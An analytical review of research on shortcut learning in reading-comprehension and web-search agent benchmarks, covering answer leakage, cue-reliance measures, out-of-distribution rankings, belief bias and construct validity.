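One test of how early answers appear ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 200 questions from each of seven datasets. On one dataset, OpenSeeker, the model averaged 50.2 searches per solved question, but the answer first appeared in round 2.5 on average. A round can include several searches. In 20 percent of the solved questions, the model named the answer before any retrieved text contained it. The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence a question requires, although an agent may need further searches to recognise an answer it has already seen.

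Deng and colleagues built the FORT dataset to make shortcuts harder. They chose obscure subjects, spread the facts over different sources and made the clues vaguer, for example by changing "1863" to "the second half of the nineteenth century". When they removed these protections step by step, the model's accuracy rose from 64.2 to 92.0 percent and its average number of searches fell from 92.3 to 30.7. These changes reflect more than shortcuts, because vague clues also make a question harder for an agent that uses none. The model also named the answer before finding evidence in 26.1 percent of the questions it solved without the protections, compared with 12.7 percent with them, which is a more direct sign of shortcuts.

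The protections also made FORT somewhat more useful for training. A model trained on 3,000 recorded searches from FORT scored 63.9 percent on BrowseComp, compared with 60.7 percent when it was trained on 3,000 from other datasets, chosen to involve the same number of search calls.

Automatically written questions can have the same problem as HotpotQA's. In *Dr. Free* (2026), a language model writes practice questions for search agents from a starting passage. The paper gives examples that are labelled as requiring two to four steps, but the passage states their answers directly. The labels recorded how many steps were requested, not how many the questions needed.

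### Finding a benchmark's answers on the web

An agent with web access can also find the test question and its answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six medical benchmarks for such leaks, mostly using the agent Tongyi Deep Research. The agent retrieved the answers to about 24 percent of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark that many exam-preparation websites reproduce, but to less than 3 percent of those in MedQA.

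When the agent found the answer, it usually responded correctly. In the largest group of MedMCQA questions with a leaked answer, it got 97.5 percent right, compared with 87.3 percent on the whole benchmark. Wang and colleagues report accuracy above 95 percent regardless of difficulty, but their figure for 22 such questions in MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark, is 72.7 percent.

Leaks raise benchmark scores by up to 4 percent, according to an estimate from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The estimate appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8 percent, and its score of 20.8 percent on questions where its searches returned no suspicious web addresses. But the agent found an explicit answer to only 3 of the questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty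 between the two groups.

### Whether finding evidence is still the harder part

*Demystifying deep search* (2025) introduced WebDetective, a benchmark of 200 questions about Wikipedia that is designed to block two shortcuts. The first is following steps spelled out in the question. "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" gives an agent every step, so the WebDetective version is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The second is finding the answer through a chance mention on some other page. To prevent this, the researchers masked names so that an agent can discover each person in the chain only from the previous page.

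The best of 25 models, o3-Pro, answered 56.0 percent of the questions correctly. GPT-5 had the highest search score, 80.0 percent, but answered only 50.5 percent correctly. The paper concludes that using evidence is a key bottleneck, whereas Yuan and colleagues had found that answering was relatively easy once the agent had the right text. This difference may arise because iSQuAD usually requires the agent to copy a phrase from one sentence, while WebDetective requires it to combine two to four facts.

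The gap between GPT-5's two scores probably exaggerates the difficulty of using retrieved text. The search score also counts facts that a model never retrieved but could recall when asked about them separately. In addition, the evidence isn't always conclusive. For example, Kane Cornes and his brother could have had different fathers, so an agent might reasonably hesitate to infer the answer from the brother's family.

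*LiveBrowseComp* also suggests that agents have trouble using what they find. Four models retrieved documents that supported the right answer but used that evidence within the next three rounds only 25 to 32 percent of the time.

Finding evidence is still difficult, even for HotpotQA questions. *DetouR* (2026) examined the Wikipedia pages that four agents needed for these questions but never retrieved. Depending on the agent, 53 to 73 percent of the missing pages were linked from a page in the top three results of an earlier search.

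## What shortcuts imply about the generality of a model's reading

Yuan and colleagues hid the passage because they thought that shallow matching limits a model's generality. Reading can be general in at least three senses:

- Transfer is success on other datasets of the same task, such as NewsQA for a model trained on SQuAD.
- Resistance to misleading cues is success on questions where a cue points to a wrong answer.
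- Finding evidence is success when the model must first search for the text that contains the answer.

A model can generalize to new datasets but fail when a passage is altered. For example, a program that always takes its answer from the sentence most similar to the question would transfer well to any dataset whose questions repeat the passage's words. But a sentence added to the passage that repeats the question's words without answering it would still mislead the program.

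### The argument in five premises

The short form of the argument is that models use shortcuts, so they can't really read. The full argument needs five premises, which support different conclusions:

1. Many benchmark questions allow a shortcut. This is a fact about the questions. It makes a high score less informative but implies no limit on a model's reading in any of the three senses.
2. Models trained on these questions come to use the shortcut. Lai and colleagues' matched questions support this for BiDAF and BERT. The premise is necessary for the conclusions about transfer and misleading cues, but it establishes neither by itself.
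3. A model that uses a shortcut gives a wrong answer when the shortcut leads to one. This supports a limit on resistance to misleading cues.
4. The shortcut works less often in other datasets than in the training data. Together with premise 2, this supports a limit on transfer.
5. Using shortcuts in visible text doesn't teach a model to search. This supports a limit on finding evidence.

The evidence for premise 3 is fairly direct, since Jia and Liang's added sentences misled all the models they tested. Premise 5 is true but has little to do with shortcuts. A model that always receives the whole passage gets no practice searching, even if it reads every word properly. The agents' trouble finding text in iNewsQA therefore shows that searching is a separate skill, not that shortcuts prevented them from learning it.

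Premise 4 depends on how similar the datasets are. To test it, researchers need a way to measure, without using other datasets, how much a model relies on a cue.

### Splitting a test set by whether the cue works

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, propose such a measure. It has four steps:

1. Choose a feature linked to the cue, such as the number of words between the answer and the nearest question word, and calculate it for every test question.
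2. Split the questions at a threshold, for instance seven words.
3. Measure the model's exact match on each part.
4. Compare the two scores.

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly when the answer is near a question word and 72 percent when it isn't. Its accuracy falls by 18 points, a relative drop of (90 − 72) / 90, or 20 percent.

The original procedure takes a plain difference between the two parts' scores and estimates it cautiously, although later work by some of the same researchers describes the result as a relative fall. Mikula and colleagues draw 800 questions at random from each part, score the model, and repeat this 100 times. They then subtract the top of the likely range for the lower-scoring part from the bottom of the likely range for the other. In the example, the ranges would be roughly 69 to 75 and 88 to 92, so the reported gap would be about 13 points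 instead of 18. However, they also set the thresholds to make BERT's gaps as large as possible, which may be part of why BERT came out as the most dependent on cues.

A model can also reduce its gap by doing worse on the questions where the cue works, so Mikula and colleagues report the score on the lower-scoring part as well.

The two parts may also differ in difficulty. If an answer is far from the question's words, any reader may have to connect more of the text to find it. SQuAD's validation questions have answers from several people, so the researchers could calculate the same gap for humans. They found a considerable gap only for answer length, probably because people disagree about where a long answer begins and ends. Most models had a similar gap there. For the other features, human accuracy gives little sign of a difference in difficulty, though people may find a question harder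 and still answer it correctly.

SQuAD's training questions alone don't easily explain the results for language models that answer from a prompt. T0, which was not trained on SQuAD, depended on the cues even more than models that were. Flan-T5 was trained on SQuAD and more than 1,800 other tasks, and the gaps between its scores on questions with and without the cues were almost as small as people's. T0 may have learned similar cues elsewhere, or the questions without cues may be harder for models in ways that human scores don't reveal.

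The measure shows only indirectly whether a model resists misleading cues. A question whose answer is far from the question's words may have no wrong answer close to them, and so no misleading cue to resist.

### Ranking models by shortcuts and by other datasets

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used this measure to check whether a model's scores on other datasets indicate how much it relies on shortcuts. They took ten models trained only on SQuAD. Some were among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the rest were their own.

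They ranked the models by reliance on five shortcuts: expecting the answer to be near question words, to be an entity of the type asked for, to share rare words with the question, to come from a passage with many of the question's words, or to have a typical length. They also ranked the models by exact match on each of five out-of-distribution datasets and on SQuAD's own validation set. To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ:

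τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the third column below counts how many of them each dataset puts in the same order as the average shortcut ranking, based on the individual scores in the paper's appendix. The last column shows RoBERTa-large's average drop in performance across the shortcuts, which the researchers measured in a separate experiment after training it on each dataset.

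| Dataset | τ with average shortcut ranking | Pairs in the same order | Fall after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 40 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 39 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 38 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (validation set) | 0.70 | 37 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 27 | 16.21% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 24 | 3.22% |

The paper is inconsistent about two of the correlations. Its chart gives 0.81 for TriviaQA and 0.76 for AdversarialQA, but its summary table gives 0.87 and 0.78. Correlations calculated from the scores in the appendix match the chart, so the summary table is probably wrong.

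The choice of dataset can change which model looks best. T5-large came first on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, but its average fall was 4.65 percent, compared with 3.61 percent for ELECTRA-large, which relied least on shortcuts. T5-large's fall was 29 percent larger, although the paper gives the difference as 23 percent.

Štefánik and colleagues conclude that some out-of-distribution datasets are much worse than SQuAD at revealing shortcut use. This seems right for SearchQA and Natural Questions. More than a third of the time, two unrelated rankings of ten models would give a τ at least as far from zero as SearchQA's. The researchers suspect unusual formatting is the cause. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and those in Natural Questions contain references, so the scores may largely reflect how well a model handles the format.

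The high correlations are harder to interpret. NewsQA agrees with the shortcut ranking on only one more pair of models than SQuAD's validation set does. Yet the cues work about as well in SQuAD's validation set as in its training set, so using them doesn't lower a model's score there. Much of the agreement is more likely to arise because stronger models do better at everything. The four models that relied least on shortcuts were all large versions of their type.

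The agreement also comes mostly from one shortcut. For the top four datasets in the table, τ was between 0.72 and 0.82 with the ranking by distance from question words, but between 0.09 and 0.29 with the ranking by answer length. A good score on NewsQA is therefore weak evidence of how much a model relies on other cues.

### Why a shared shortcut helps on new data

If another dataset contains the same cue, a model can do well on it without giving up the shortcut. Let *s* be the share of a dataset's questions on which the cue works:

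score = *s* × accuracy where the cue works + (1 − *s*) × accuracy where it doesn't

Suppose model A scores 90 percent with the cue and 72 percent without it, as in the earlier example, and model B scores 84 percent with it and 80 percent without it.

| Share of questions where the cue works | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.4 | 83.2 |
| 20% | 75.6 | 80.8 |

Model B relies less on the cue and does better without it. But if the cue works on 80 percent of the questions in both SQuAD and the new dataset, model A scores higher on both. Model B scores higher only when the cue works on less than about 57 percent of the questions. Premise 4 is therefore false for datasets that share a cue, and good transfer between them is not evidence that a model resists misleading cues.

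The last column of the previous table suggests that reading benchmarks share cues. RoBERTa-large relied on the shortcuts at least slightly whichever dataset it was trained on, and about five times as much after TriviaQA or SearchQA as after SQuAD. However, Štefánik and colleagues measured this reliance only on SQuAD's questions, which were new to models trained on other data, so some of the difference may come from unfamiliar questions rather than from cues in TriviaQA or SearchQA. The results also show that a dataset can be useful for comparing models but bad for training them. TriviaQA had the highest correlation with the shortcut ranking, but training on it produced one of the models most dependent on shortcuts.

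When Mikula and colleagues tried to make BERT rely less on cues, they also found that lower reliance and better transfer did not always go together. The adjustable-weight method of Clark and colleagues reduced the gaps most on average, but F1 on three other datasets fell by an average of 5.3 points. A method that lowers the model's confidence on questions the cue solves raised F1 on those datasets by 2.3 points. When they used this method against the distance cue, F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points even though the model's reliance on the cue grew by 1.1 points. They trained each version only once, so a change as small as 1.1 points could be due to chance. Still, better transfer isn't proof that a method has removed a shortcut.

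This problem also arises outside reading comprehension. Across many benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data, which some take as a sign that harmful cues are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can result from pooling different kinds of examples. In the invented example above, model A scores higher on both datasets when the cue usually works, and we can see that model B is better on the examples where the cue fails only by scoring those examples separately.

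### People use the same cues

One objection is that shortcuts are a normal part of reading. People who want to know when something happened often scan the page for a date, and we don't conclude that they can't read.

A reader can use a cue to find a likely answer and still check it before accepting it. Jia and Liang's misleading sentences lowered people's scores far less than models' scores, so people who used word matching on that test must mostly have checked what the matching sentence said. Checking takes time, though, and readers in a hurry often got QuALITY's questions wrong.

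Comparing models with people also can't establish what a test should require. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, draw on psychological research about reading but don't think models need to imitate human readers. They distinguish the behaviour a test requires from how a system produces it. On this view, a model could process text very differently from people and still read well. A humanlike habit of scanning for dates would still be a weakness if it often led to wrong answers.

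### A cue can be reliable in practice

Another objection is that a model should use a cue that usually works, but a cue that works in a benchmark may not work outside it. Sugawara and colleagues argue that the line between bias and knowledge depends on how widely a pattern holds. A pattern that holds only in one dataset is a bias of that dataset. One that holds in everyday experience is common sense, though it can fail in unusual situations, and one that holds without exception in the real world is factual knowledge.

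By this standard, only some of the cues in SQuAD are biases. Expecting the answer in the first sentence is a bias, because it depends on how the crowdworkers wrote the questions. Knowing that "when" asks for a time, however, is part of knowing English. If a passage is certain to answer a "when" question with a date, and it contains only one date, choosing that date is valid reasoning in any dataset.

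The weak point is "certainly", because real texts often don't answer the question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tested 39 language models from seven families and found that most had a strong tendency to answer even when the text lacked enough information. Training them to decline can introduce new shortcuts. When the answerable and unanswerable training examples came from different sources, models could learn to recognise the source instead of judging whether the text was sufficient.

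Expectations about the world are another cue that usually works. In *Locke's Holiday*, Søgaard (2021) gave reading systems short texts that contradict common beliefs. One text reads, "Washington is a number. Boston is a city." Asked what Washington is, the systems answered "a city". In another, Queen Elizabeth cries, "My kingdom for a cough drop". When asked what she wanted, both systems whose answers the paper lists chose "my kingdom".

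People also tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true, an error psychologists call belief bias. But when three people answered each of 20 handwritten questions about these texts, all 60 answers were correct.

Søgaard then generated 11,699 similar items automatically by replacing the nouns in the handwritten ones. The four systems answered between 10 and 30 percent of these exactly right, compared with 59 to 87 percent on SQuAD 2.0. He suggests that systems with stronger language models may be more prone to belief bias, but his results don't clearly support this. The older ELMo-BiDAF had the highest exact-match score, 30.4 percent against 26.7 for a system based on RoBERTa, but the RoBERTa system had a higher F1 score, 39.0 against 34.6.

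Belief bias also doesn't fully explain the low scores. In one generated text, "Bondsman is a winning post. Megillah is a giantism", a system was asked what a bondsman is and answered "Megillah". No common belief connects those two words. When all the nouns were random like this, the system got only 21 percent right, compared with 15 percent when some were chosen to be similar. Søgaard attributes most of the errors to conflict with common beliefs, but the strangeness of the sentences could also cause them. The handwritten items are better evidence of belief bias, although there are few of them.

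The tests with invented and contradictory facts showed that later language models also tend to do worse when a text conflicts with what they have learned, though the drop is much smaller for some models than for others.

Even if a model is usually right when it gives the expected answer instead of relying on the text, its average accuracy can understate how much its errors matter. People often consult a text because they don't know what it says, and the most useful parts may be those they would not have guessed. A model that replaces unexpected statements with familiar ones gets those parts wrong.

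### A model that uses a cue may also have the skill

If a model can answer without a cue when necessary, its use of the cue implies little about its ability to read. The drops in performance that Štefánik and colleagues measured are consistent with models being able to do this. BERT, the model most affected by the answer's distance from question words, performed at least 11.6 percent worse when the answer was far away. Even if the true drop were twice as large, BERT would still have answered most of those questions correctly. Similarly, the language models that benefited from cues when the nouns were missing could judge ordinary sentence pairs without those cues.

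Srikanth and Rudinger defend this position for inference between sentences. But Elazar and colleagues studied more tasks and found that models trained on full inputs sometimes do rely on the cues.

The two findings are compatible, because a model may have a skill and still not use it on a particular question. A model that answers correctly without the cue has some of the skill, even if it fails when the cue is misleading.

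This objection is strong against the claim that models can't read, but it doesn't show that a model will work through each premise when a cue is misleading. If the model can do this but doesn't, the skill doesn't help someone who relies on its answer.

### Ruling out other explanations of a high score

The objections concern what follows when a model uses a shortcut. Research on testing starts from the score and asks what it is evidence of. Construct validity is the extent to which a test score supports claims about the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Sugawara and colleagues take the concept from psychology and apply six aspects of it to reading benchmarks:

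- Content: the questions cover a suitable range of reading skills.
- Substantive: answering the questions requires the intended steps.
- Structural: the scores reflect the different parts of the skill.
- Generalisability: the scores are reliable, and findings carry over to other datasets and models.
- External: the scores relate as expected to results on other language tasks.
- Consequential: the model is safe to use in practice, for instance when someone tries to mislead it.

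Transfer falls under the generalisability aspect, and resistance to misleading cues mostly under the consequential aspect. Sugawara and colleagues consider the substantive aspect the most important for explaining reading comprehension. Shortcuts threaten this aspect directly because they let a model reach the answer without the intended steps.

In one example, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps, wanders a long way and finally goes into a forest. The question is "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" A reader should recognise that "she" is the princess and that climbing out was an escape. But a model might get the answer, "forest", just by looking for a place, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model recognised either of these things.

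Sugawara and colleagues suggest asking related questions, such as who escaped and where she escaped from. A model that only looks for a place would have trouble with the first question. They also propose questions about the whole situation, such as what would have happened if the mother had been awake. To answer these, a reader has to combine the events into a coherent picture, which psychologists call a situation model. They say most existing benchmarks seem to test this poorly.

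*On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) sets a similar standard, that someone understands a text if they can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. A benchmark can ask only some of those questions, and if most of the ones it asks can be answered with a shortcut, success on them is weak evidence that a model can answer the rest. One remedy the paper describes is to pair nearly identical questions that have different answers, such as "Which city would have more trees?" and "Which city would have fewer trees?" A model that relies on a cue shared by both questions gives the same answer twice, so it gets at least one wrong.

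*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The first figure is generous, because even a claim that the tasks were realistic could count as evidence. The paper recommends measuring only the intended ability, for example by testing separately for any background knowledge that a question also requires.

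Using several benchmarks helps only if they have different flaws. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care about a model's capabilities rather than its score on a particular test, and suggests that many separate measurements should estimate a capability better than any one of them. This works well for independent errors, such as wrong reference answers in a single dataset. But if SQuAD, NewsQA and TriviaQA all reward word matching, averaging their scores won't remove the effect of word matching. Kearns also found that existing statistical methods for estimating capabilities from many scores tended to measure model size instead. Model size may also have contributed to the agreement between Štefánik and colleagues' rankings.

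The same standard applies to claims that a model can't read. If a model fails on "Bondsman is a winning post", a researcher has to rule out that the strangeness of the sentence caused the failure before concluding that the model reads poorly, just as they have to rule out that it simply picked the nearest place when it correctly answers "forest".
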